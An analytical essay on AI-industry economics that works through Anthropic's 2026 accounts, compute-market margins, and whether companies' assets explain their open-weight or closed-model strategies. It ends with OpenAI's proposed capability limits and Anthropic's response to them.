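When computing is short, the high price of tokens benefits companies that still pay an older, lower price for computing. Suppose the computing needed to serve one customer used to rent for 10, and a shortage has pushed the price of the model's output from 12 to 40. A lab that signed a three-year contract before the shortage still pays 10 and makes 30. A lab that rents by the month has to outbid other labs for the same machine, which could push the rent to nearly 40. The cloud company would then collect most of the gain.

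The cloud can keep that gain only until it needs more chips. If Nvidia knows that a chip now earns its owner four times as much, it can charge more for the next one. TSMC can likewise charge Nvidia more if TSMC's factories are full. As contracts expire, the gain therefore passes from buyer to supplier until it reaches the part of the supply chain where other companies find it hardest to add capacity.

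Anthropic's third quarter fits this. The company spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, about half of its total computing bill, so the owners of that computing collected part of the gain. SpaceX may have been one of them. Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In October 2026, SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh credits to its AI business.

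Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its own infrastructure comes into use. This would let Anthropic keep more of the gain while the shortage lasts. If the shortage ends, its long-term contracts could leave it paying more than the market price.

Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, whose argument Narayanan and Kapur summarise, expect the value to go to hardware owners and to the companies that put models to work. They expect the labs, which sit between these two layers, to capture little. Narayanan and Kapur mostly agree but think Garicano and Saa-Requejo underrate the labs' ability to move into products.

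### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's accounts are the most complete evidence on whether a lab can make money. The table's revenue and operating results for the second and third quarters of 2026 come from the amended prospectus, as Rijo reports them. The other figures come from Sacra or Tully, or from subtracting one total from another.

| Billions of dollars | January–March | April–June | July–September |
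|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic became much more efficient in its use of computing before the third quarter of 2026. In early 2025 it took in about 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, according to Lorica. In the second quarter of 2026, its spending on computing rose by about 32 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. But in the third quarter, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and spending on computing by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue.

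Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to the short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. It doesn't disclose the premium it paid for short-term computing, but even a premium of 13% over the cost under long contracts would have been about $575 million, slightly more than the operating loss. Excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

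Anthropic's net losses are much larger, but they are a poor measure of how its business is performing. It lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose as the company became more valuable. Over the first nine months of 2026, its operations generated $6.6 billion in net cash, according to Sacra.

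Anthropic relies on programmers, but its revenue is also spread across many customers. No customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together supplied about 25%, with their share falling to 21% in the third quarter. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from 950 a year earlier, and together they supplied 74% of revenue. The greater danger may be that many of these customers are buying coding tools. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) warns that the company's revenue base will narrow if businesses' demand for these tools levels off or splits between specialised products.

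Customers have committed to pay Anthropic far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. At the end of September, its signed customer contracts were worth $13.8 billion in future revenue, less than one quarter's revenue. Its own commitments for the following twelve months were $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could pay even if growth stopped, but not for many years. Kahn reports that it is trying to close the gap by offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

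### Why revenue per dollar of computing isn't a gross margin

When revenue is 1.72 times the cost of computing, computing takes 58 cents of each dollar of revenue and leaves about 42%. That cost includes the computing used to train and research new models. The 42% therefore can't be compared directly with Anthropic's gross margin of 85% in the first half of the year, because gross margin subtracts only the direct cost of serving customers.

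For example, a lab with revenue of 100 might spend 15 on serving customers and 33 on training. Its revenue is 2.08 times its computing costs, and its gross margin is 85%. If either cost rises by 10 the next year while revenue stays the same, the ratio falls to 1.72. The gross margin stays at 85% if the increase is in training, but drops to 75% if it is in serving customers. Selling tokens has become less profitable only in the second case. Anthropic's ratio fell by the same amount in the third quarter, but we can't tell from that alone whether selling tokens had become less profitable.

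Reports of how much Anthropic spends on research computing also conflict. Kahn puts spending in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, a total of $12.1 billion. Sacra's totals imply that all computing and infrastructure cost only about $8.9 billion in that period, so the $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as staff. If so, research computing would have cost about $6.5 billion ($8.9 billion minus $2.4 billion), which is less than three times the cost of serving customers rather than four times.

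The gross margin also depends on how Anthropic counts cloud providers' share of its sales, which was probably about 8% of revenue in the first half. Anthropic treats this share as a marketing expense. Counting it as a direct cost would lower the gross margin from 85% to about 78%. Leaving it out of revenue, as OpenAI does with its sales through Azure, would lower the margin to about 84% and the third-quarter ratio from 1.72 to about 1.6.

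None of these choices makes selling tokens look unprofitable, but future profits depend a good deal on the cloud providers' terms. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) object that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft or how much it earns through each of them. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to ask for these figures.

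### Margins in the other layers

In the autumn of 2025, chipmakers were by far the most profitable part of the AI industry, while the labs were still losing money. Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter ending in October 2025, with a gross margin of about 73% and net profit of $31.9 billion, or 56% of revenue. In the last three months of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing.

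Microsoft's cloud business was also very profitable, but its gross margin fell from 73% in the quarter to September 2023 to 71% a year later and 68% in the same quarter of 2025, which Microsoft attributed to its investment in AI infrastructure. Microsoft's capital spending rose from $20.0 billion to $34.9 billion between the 2024 and 2025 quarters. *The Information* reported in October 2025 that Oracle's gross margin on renting out servers with Nvidia chips was only about 14% in the quarter to August. A cloud company could therefore sell something scarce and still pass much of the gain to its chip supplier.

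Microsoft still earns high profits from selling software and computing together. In the quarter to September 2026, the segment containing Azure and Office had an operating margin of about 53%. Much of that profit could come from Office, so the margin doesn't measure how profitable AI computing is.

Nvidia had a lower gross margin than Anthropic has had since, but it keeps far more of its gross profit. Nvidia spent about 8% of its revenue on research and development in that 2025 quarter. The $9.7 billion in Kahn's report is about 60% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. A lab has to spend most of its gross profit on staying at the frontier, and much of that spending goes back to its computing suppliers.

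OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show the same flow of money more starkly. According to Cape Fear Advisors, citing figures that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified, the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, more than OpenAI's entire revenue. Revenue was growing quickly, from a reported $3.7 billion or so in 2024, but costs in 2025 were 2.6 times revenue.

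Anthropic was in a similar position in early 2025 and made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI may still become profitable despite its losses in 2025, but Anthropic's profit doesn't prove that it can, because OpenAI serves many more people who pay nothing.

### Profits in a boom

While the market is growing fast, a lab's current profit margin is a poor guide to its margin once the market matures. US railway capital earned estimated direct and indirect returns of 15% a year through 1860, while demand exceeded capacity. Many of the railway companies went bankrupt when the network matured and capacity caught up with demand.

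Some of today's demand for tokens may not last. Narayanan and Kapur mention companies that ranked employees by token use, which rewards waste. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter might be an early sign that demand is levelling off, or just a pause. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, considers this the biggest open question about the company's finances. If revenue keeps growing exponentially, Anthropic can easily pay for the computing it has ordered, but if demand for Claude Code and its other products is nearly saturated, it could struggle.

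Growth can also make a lab look less profitable than it will be later. Anthropic trains models for a much larger market than it has now, and pays extra to get computing power at short notice because it needs more than it planned. Narayanan and Kapur expect these costs to fall when larger training runs stop producing much better models.

But a slowdown in progress would also help rivals. A lab might earn 100 and spend 15 on serving customers, 43 on training and 42 on everything else, and so break even. If better models become too hard to build and it cuts training costs to 10, it makes a profit of 33. But its rivals then have time to catch up. If competition halves its prices and it sells no more than before, it earns 50, spends 67 and loses 17. It may also still owe suppliers for the computing it had reserved for training.

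## Whether what companies own explains what they bet on

If models become interchangeable, Anthropic may owe billions for computing it can't use, while Microsoft will pay less for the models inside Copilot. Nadella expects models to become interchangeable and the labs don't, which fits the idea that each company bets on the outcome that suits its assets. But people got that idea by looking at Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has to be tested on other companies.

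### A prediction that can fail

If what a company owns explains what it bets on, we should be able to predict what it does with its best model from how it earns most of its money. A company that mainly sells something else, such as computing, chips or advertising, should help make models cheap and widespread by publishing the weights or charging little. A company that mainly sells models should keep the weights secret and charge as much as it can. A cloud company that kept its best model's weights secret and charged a high price for it would be evidence against the idea, as would a model seller that gave its best model away.

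The test has to use each company's best model, because many developers give away a weaker one. OpenAI published gpt-oss but kept GPT-5 closed, and Google publishes its small Gemma models but not Gemini. If the weaker models counted, nearly every company would seem to want cheap models.

| Company | Main revenue | Prediction | What it does with its best model | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Shopping, cloud | Spread | Publishes Ergo's weights and sells it cheaply | Good |
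| Nvidia | Chips | Spread | Publishes the weights of its Nemotron models | Good |
| Alibaba | Shopping, cloud | Spread | Keeps Qwen4-Max closed but sells it cheaply | Partial |
| Meta | Advertising | Spread | Keeps Muse Wonder closed, after years of publishing Llama | Poor |
| Google | Advertising | Spread | Keeps Gemini closed | Poor |
| Moonshot | Models | Guard | Publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | Poor |
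| Mistral | Models | Guard | Publishes Large 4's weights | Poor |

Tossing a coin would get three or four of the seven right, so the prediction does no better than chance. A more careful account of what each company owns can explain some of the cases it got wrong, but adjusting a theory after seeing the results makes it look better than it is.

### Amazon's open model and Nvidia's

Amazon's cloud business made more than half of the company's operating profit in 2024. When Amazon launched its Nova models that December, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told customers that "the cost of compute really matters" as their use of AI grows, according to Fortune (2024). Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s new AI cloud strategy is ripped straight from the e-commerce playbook*, compared the approach with the one that built Amazon's online store. By July 2026, the company's technology chief, Werner Vogels, was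 saying that companies were shifting to cheaper open models, Fortune (2026) reports. Uber had used up its full-year AI budget in four months.

Ergo's licence indicates more exactly what Amazon wants to make cheap. Customers can run, change and redistribute the model without paying a licence fee. But a company that takes in more than $20 million in any 12 months, including its affiliates' revenue, needs a separate agreement with Amazon to sell Ergo as a hosted service, according to The Rundown AI. A bank can therefore run Ergo on its own computers without paying Amazon, while Microsoft would need Amazon's permission to offer it on Azure. Like Spolsky's hotel owner, who wants cheap flights to Miami but not cheap hotels, Amazon is trying to turn models into a commodity without doing the same to hosting.

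Amazon also tuned Ergo for its own chips. A fast mode, still in limited preview, produces 2,200 tokens a second but depends on a new Amazon chip. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on models and chips, said the company would tune its partners' models for the same chip (Millward, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, 2026). Amazon can then earn money from the chip even when a customer prefers Claude.

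Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it the opposite incentive, since the stake would lose value if models became cheap. So far Ergo doesn't threaten that stake much. Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip business, said that Amazon's own engineers still like using Claude for some work and choose Ergo when time or cost matters most, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

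Nvidia's interest in cheap models is less obvious, because labs with high margins spend much of their money on chips. The investor Gavin Baker argued in July that infrastructure companies earn more when labs earn a smaller margin. MBI Deep Dives quotes him as saying this is probably the main reason Nvidia's chief executive cares so much about open models. Baker thinks another motive, the fear of selling to a single dominant buyer, has faded.

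His argument works only if people use a lot more AI when it gets cheaper. Suppose a lab with revenue of 100 spends 15 on computing for customers and 33 on computing for training, then cuts its prices by 10%. If the elasticity of demand is 1.1, the lab needs more chips. But if usage responds as weakly as it did in the OpenRouter usage study, revenue falls by more than 9 and the computing for customers barely rises. If the lab then cuts its training budget by even a tenth of the lost revenue, its total spending on computing falls. Nvidia could therefore lose from cheap models in the short run.

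Nvidia's own open models put little pressure on the labs. Amazon reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra completed 4% of its private programming tasks, while Ergo completed 65%. Nvidia gives up very little by publishing a model that weak, so its conduct fits the prediction but isn't strong evidence for it.

### Alibaba's cheap, closed flagship

Alibaba's cloud segment took in 61 billion yuan (roughly $9 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, 53% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). Its AI lab and apps took in only 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Alibaba should therefore gain much more from selling computing than from keeping a model proprietary.

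In August Alibaba seemed to agree. It launched its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, and said it would publish the weights within about a week (Zhang, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, 2026). But in November it kept the weights of the successor, Qwen4-Max, closed and said only that smaller Qwen4 models would arrive soon (EconoTimes, *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests*, 2026). Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing smaller models from the same families, so Qwen3.8-Max may have been the exception.

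Alibaba closed the model but also made it cheaper. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, as Stan reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026), a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max cost overseas. Customers can't take a closed model to another host, so the low price brings them to Alibaba's cloud and apps. Amazon protects its hosting business with a licence, and Alibaba can do it with secrecy. (Alibaba does lose some foreign customers this way, because companies that won't send their data to a Chinese supplier can no longer run the flagship themselves.)

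A company's assets may therefore be a better guide to its prices than to whether it publishes its weights. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but charges $10 per million output tokens, more than twice Alibaba's price for a closed model. Amazon charges $3 for Ergo. So the two cloud companies charge less than the lab, as one would expect from their assets.

Quality could also explain these prices, because the cheaper models scored much lower on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0. Stan reports that Alibaba's own charts give Qwen4-Max 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 67.2. Amazon gives Ergo 46.2.

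Alibaba may also want its models to bring in more money, because the loss in its AI lab and apps had tripled in a year and exceeded the cloud segment's adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan, according to 饶. But this is unlikely to be its main aim, since it cut a model's price by a quarter.

### Meta after Llama

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's openness much as this theory does. He wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so publishing Llama didn't undercut its revenue as it would a lab's. He also didn't want Meta to depend on another company's closed system. City AM's *Meta’s Llama* lists other benefits: outside developers improved the models without pay, researchers wanted to join Meta, and the public approved.

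Then Meta began charging developers for its models, and it now keeps the best one closed. Muse Wonder costs as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. But in October 2026, Meta published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes this as a reversal.

Meta restricts its models more as they get more capable. In August it released Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under a permissive open-source licence. The 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open has a licence with "limited commercial terms", which lets many, but not all, developers use it for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Nobody outside Meta can download Muse Wonder. Meta's Alexandr Wang attributed this to security and performance, and said Meta generally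 doesn't open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

Owning an advertising business was probably never a good reason to expect a company to publish its models. A cloud company can charge anyone who runs a cheap model on its machines, but Meta earns nothing directly when others run Llama. Cheap models lower Meta's own costs, but they also help its competitors for people's attention. It therefore makes sense for Meta to publish a model when it loses little by doing so, and to stop when it has a better one to protect.

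European law may have played a part too. Kitson notes that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation rules if they pose no systemic risk. But the exemption covers only truly open models, so a model whose licence limits commercial use may not qualify.

### Google's position in every layer

Owning an advertising business explains Google's conduct even less well than it explains Meta's. People can ask an assistant questions they would otherwise have typed into Google Search, so another company's cheap assistant is a substitute for Google's main product.

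Google also works in every layer. Like the company in the contract-checking example that owns both the model and the platform, it can profit whichever layer faces competition. We therefore can't tell from its assets whether it should spread models or guard them, so its choice isn't really evidence for or against the theory.

Google's stake in Anthropic makes its position safer still. Suppose a customer moves $100 of spending from Gemini to Claude and buys Claude through Google Cloud. At Anthropic's average rates, Google would keep about $16 for making the sale, and would get about $15 more for computing if Anthropic served that customer from Google's data centres. Google would rather have sold Gemini, but it could still collect nearly a third of the money, and it also owns about 14% of Anthropic.

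The technology writer Ben Thompson suggested in May 2026 that Google's earnings from its AI investments "might be all Anthropic", and in August he thought Google's results seemed to confirm "the Anthropic hedge". In May he also asked whether DeepMind, Google's AI lab, shared the aims of Google's business. If DeepMind builds frontier models partly because its researchers want to, Google's behavior depends on its researchers as well as its assets.

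### Labs that publish what they sell

Moonshot and Mistral are the most puzzling cases. Moonshot gets over 70% of its revenue from its API, but once it releases a model's weights, any host with enough machines can offer the same model for less.

Moonshot gives up less than it seems to by publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It began selling the model in October and published the weights on 4 November, so it had a short period as the only seller. The model is also too large for most customers to run themselves.

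Moonshot also needs other companies to reach customers abroad. Alibaba has its own cloud, and Anthropic sells through the three largest American ones. Many Western companies won't send their documents to a Chinese lab, but they can use Kimi if an American host runs it. Moonshot may earn little from these companies directly, but a widely used model can build its reputation, which can attract investors and other customers.

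Mistral can make money from openness more directly. Some businesses and governments want models they can run on their own machines, and they will pay for help adapting and maintaining them. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly recalls asking Bob Young, a founder of Red Hat, how his company made money from the free operating system Linux. Young said it really sold control. Amazon makes a similar pitch for Ergo, saying customers have told it that open weights put them in control. A lab that sells this kind of help shares some of a platform's interests.

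The simplest explanation is that these labs' models offer little that free ones don't. If a lab's model is no better than a free one, V − W is zero, and keeping the weights secret won't raise it. Mistral Large 4 completed 39% of Amazon's private programming tasks, a smaller share than Ergo or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Whether openness depends on rank

Perhaps companies simply praise openness when they are behind. O'Reilly argues that every wave of computing starts with many people inventing things, and that the eventual winner gradually closes its products to keep rivals out.

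Mistral's history fits this well. It kept its first Large model closed in February 2024, when it could present the model as second only to GPT-4. It published the weights of Large 3 in December 2025, after it had fallen well behind. Amazon similarly kept its Nova models closed, then gave up most of them to concentrate on one frontier model. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* says Amazon left "a race it never led". The Rundown AI reports that DeSantis acknowledged that a year had passed since the last Nova release and that customers had been asking awkward questions. Amazon then released open weights.

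A company's rank doesn't always explain whether it opens its models, either. A company that is behind would be expected to open its models to catch up, but Amazon was already behind in 2024 and kept Nova closed. Meta closed its models after Llama 4 disappointed many developers in 2025. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max although Moonshot had just published a model that did better on Terminal-Bench.

Alibaba's and Moonshot's assets help explain that last exception. Alibaba can reach customers through its own cloud, so it doesn't need other hosts to spread its model. Rank and assets probably both matter, because a company's rank determines whether it has anything scarce to protect, and its other assets determine what it can gain by giving a model away.

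### Whether the beliefs came first

For the labs, beliefs largely led to assets, the reverse of what the theory assumes. In 2020 several of Anthropic's future founders, then at OpenAI, helped to show that language models improve predictably with more data, computing and parameters. They owned no frontier model at the time, and they founded Anthropic the next year because of what they believed about AI. Someone who expected models to become a commodity would have been unlikely to start a lab, so the heads of labs would mostly expect models to stay scarce even if owning one never changed anyone's mind.

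This explanation works less well for Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. They built their main businesses long before large language models, so they already owned clouds or sold chips when their executives had to decide what to think about models.

Microsoft is the best case for separating the two explanations because its assets changed while its chief executive stayed the same. In 2023, while Azure was the only large cloud with OpenAI's models, Nadella stressed how close the companies were, describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them". In January 2025 Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's exclusive source of computing. The next month Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel that open-source models would be a check on closed ones. He made the "winner's curse" argument shortly after the October 2025 agreement, and the essays came after Microsoft lost its exclusive licence in April 2026.

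The order of events fits the theory, but the facts about models changed at the same time. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic's models became good enough for Microsoft to pay for. Someone with nothing at stake might have changed their mind too. Microsoft also agreed to the looser terms, which would have been easier to accept if it already doubted the value of one lab's lead.

Microsoft's actions also changed less than its message. It began offering Meta's Llama 2 on Azure in July 2023 and Mistral Large in February 2024, so it was already acting as a platform while OpenAI's API was still exclusive to Azure. But telling customers then that models were interchangeable would have undermined one of the main reasons to choose Azure. Losing exclusivity may have changed what Nadella had reason to say in public more than it changed what he believed.

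### Sales talk and hedges

Nadella has suggested that companies' forecasts serve their interests. MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's truth* quotes him saying that a lab trying to raise money has to "put some numbers out there". It responds that Nadella, as head of the largest established software company, has his own reasons to believe in a particular future. It adds that Amazon, which like Microsoft had no obvious path to a leading model, also doubted that model developers would dominate.

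Meta's statements are harder to reconcile with its decision to keep its most powerful model secret. Zuckerberg suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret, and Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the industry, Kitson reports.

Vogels's message that companies were moving to cheaper open models was convenient, but it was already true on OpenRouter. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of OpenRouter's weekly tokens fell from 72% to about 33% in a year, and open-weight models took almost all of the difference, according to an analysis that MBI Deep Dives cites. However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to change models, and a share of tokens isn't a share of spending.

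Large companies' investments are not much better than their statements as evidence of what they expect, because these companies can afford to prepare both for models becoming commodities and for the opposite, and often do. Amazon publishes a cheap model and has put billions into Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia publishes open models but agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In early 2024, Alibaba bought about 36% of Moonshot, a rival that now publishes its weights.

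A bet is more informative when the company gives something up to make it. Microsoft did this when it refused to rent raw computing to new labs. Amazon gave up much less by publishing Ergo, because customers who wanted the best model would have bought Claude or GPT anyway.

### What companies ask of one another

Companies also disagree about which rules everyone should follow, most clearly on distillation. The labs forbid customers to distil their models, as one would expect. MBI Deep Dives reports that Nadella, in his July essay, called it ironic that labs claim a right to train on public data and then "impose restrictive terms on distillation".

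The complaint has some force, although API customers accept the lab's terms when they sign up, while most authors whose work is on the web never made any agreement with a lab. The complaint also suits Microsoft, because if companies could freely distil frontier models, many would train their own and might run them on Azure. But Microsoft's own consumer terms of September 2023 barred people from using the output of its AI services to train any other AI service.

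Even Meta restricted distillation while it was giving models away. Llama 2's licence barred developers from using the model's output to improve other companies' language models. Meta dropped that rule with Llama 3.1 in 2024, on condition that developers put "Llama" in the name of any model they improved this way. By then, Meta wanted developers to build on Llama more than it wanted to hold back other open models.

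The debate about open weights now also involves national rivalry. Amazon and Meta both promote their open models as American, and Wang wants the centre of open development to stay in the United States. The Rundown AI mentions reports that the American government may restrict Chinese AI companies. If the government kept Kimi out of the market, Ergo would lose its strongest open competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI would also gain, because the best remaining open model would be about twice as far behind them. Moonshot could lose many of the foreign customers it reached partly by publishing its weights.

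The limits on AI capability that OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 fit the theory least well. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

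Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argues that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, because a lab at the limit could keep training its model to finish harder tasks. Such training can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text.

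A limit could cost the labs a lot of money, as the contract-checking example shows, though neither company has described it this way. Suppose the service is worth 100 with the best model and 80 with an open one, so the lab can get at most 20. If a limit holds the best model where it is for a year while the open one improves until the service is worth 95, the lab can get at most 5, and the platform's profit without the lab rises from 50 to 65. A limit on the leaders would help Microsoft and Amazon by giving followers time to catch up.

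If assets fully determined companies' bets, the labs would be the least likely to suggest this. Altman and Brockman gave a different reason: they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They may mean it, and their concern about safety may outweigh their commercial interest here.

However, the details could reverse who benefits. Because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, a strict rule might stop developers from publishing weights above the limit. The labs that passed would then have models that no open developer could legally match. An agreed limit could also let the leading labs spend less on training without falling behind one another, and Anthropic spends more on research computing than on serving its customers.

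The difference between the two labs' responses fits their assets slightly better. OpenAI has less to lose from a limit, because ChatGPT can earn money with an ordinary model. But Kaplan objected to the measure, not to limits in general. If Anthropic rejects every workable measure, its assets will look like the better explanation. If it accepts one that holds back its best model while Moonshot and Amazon catch up, the theory will have failed for Anthropic, the company it was supposed to fit best.
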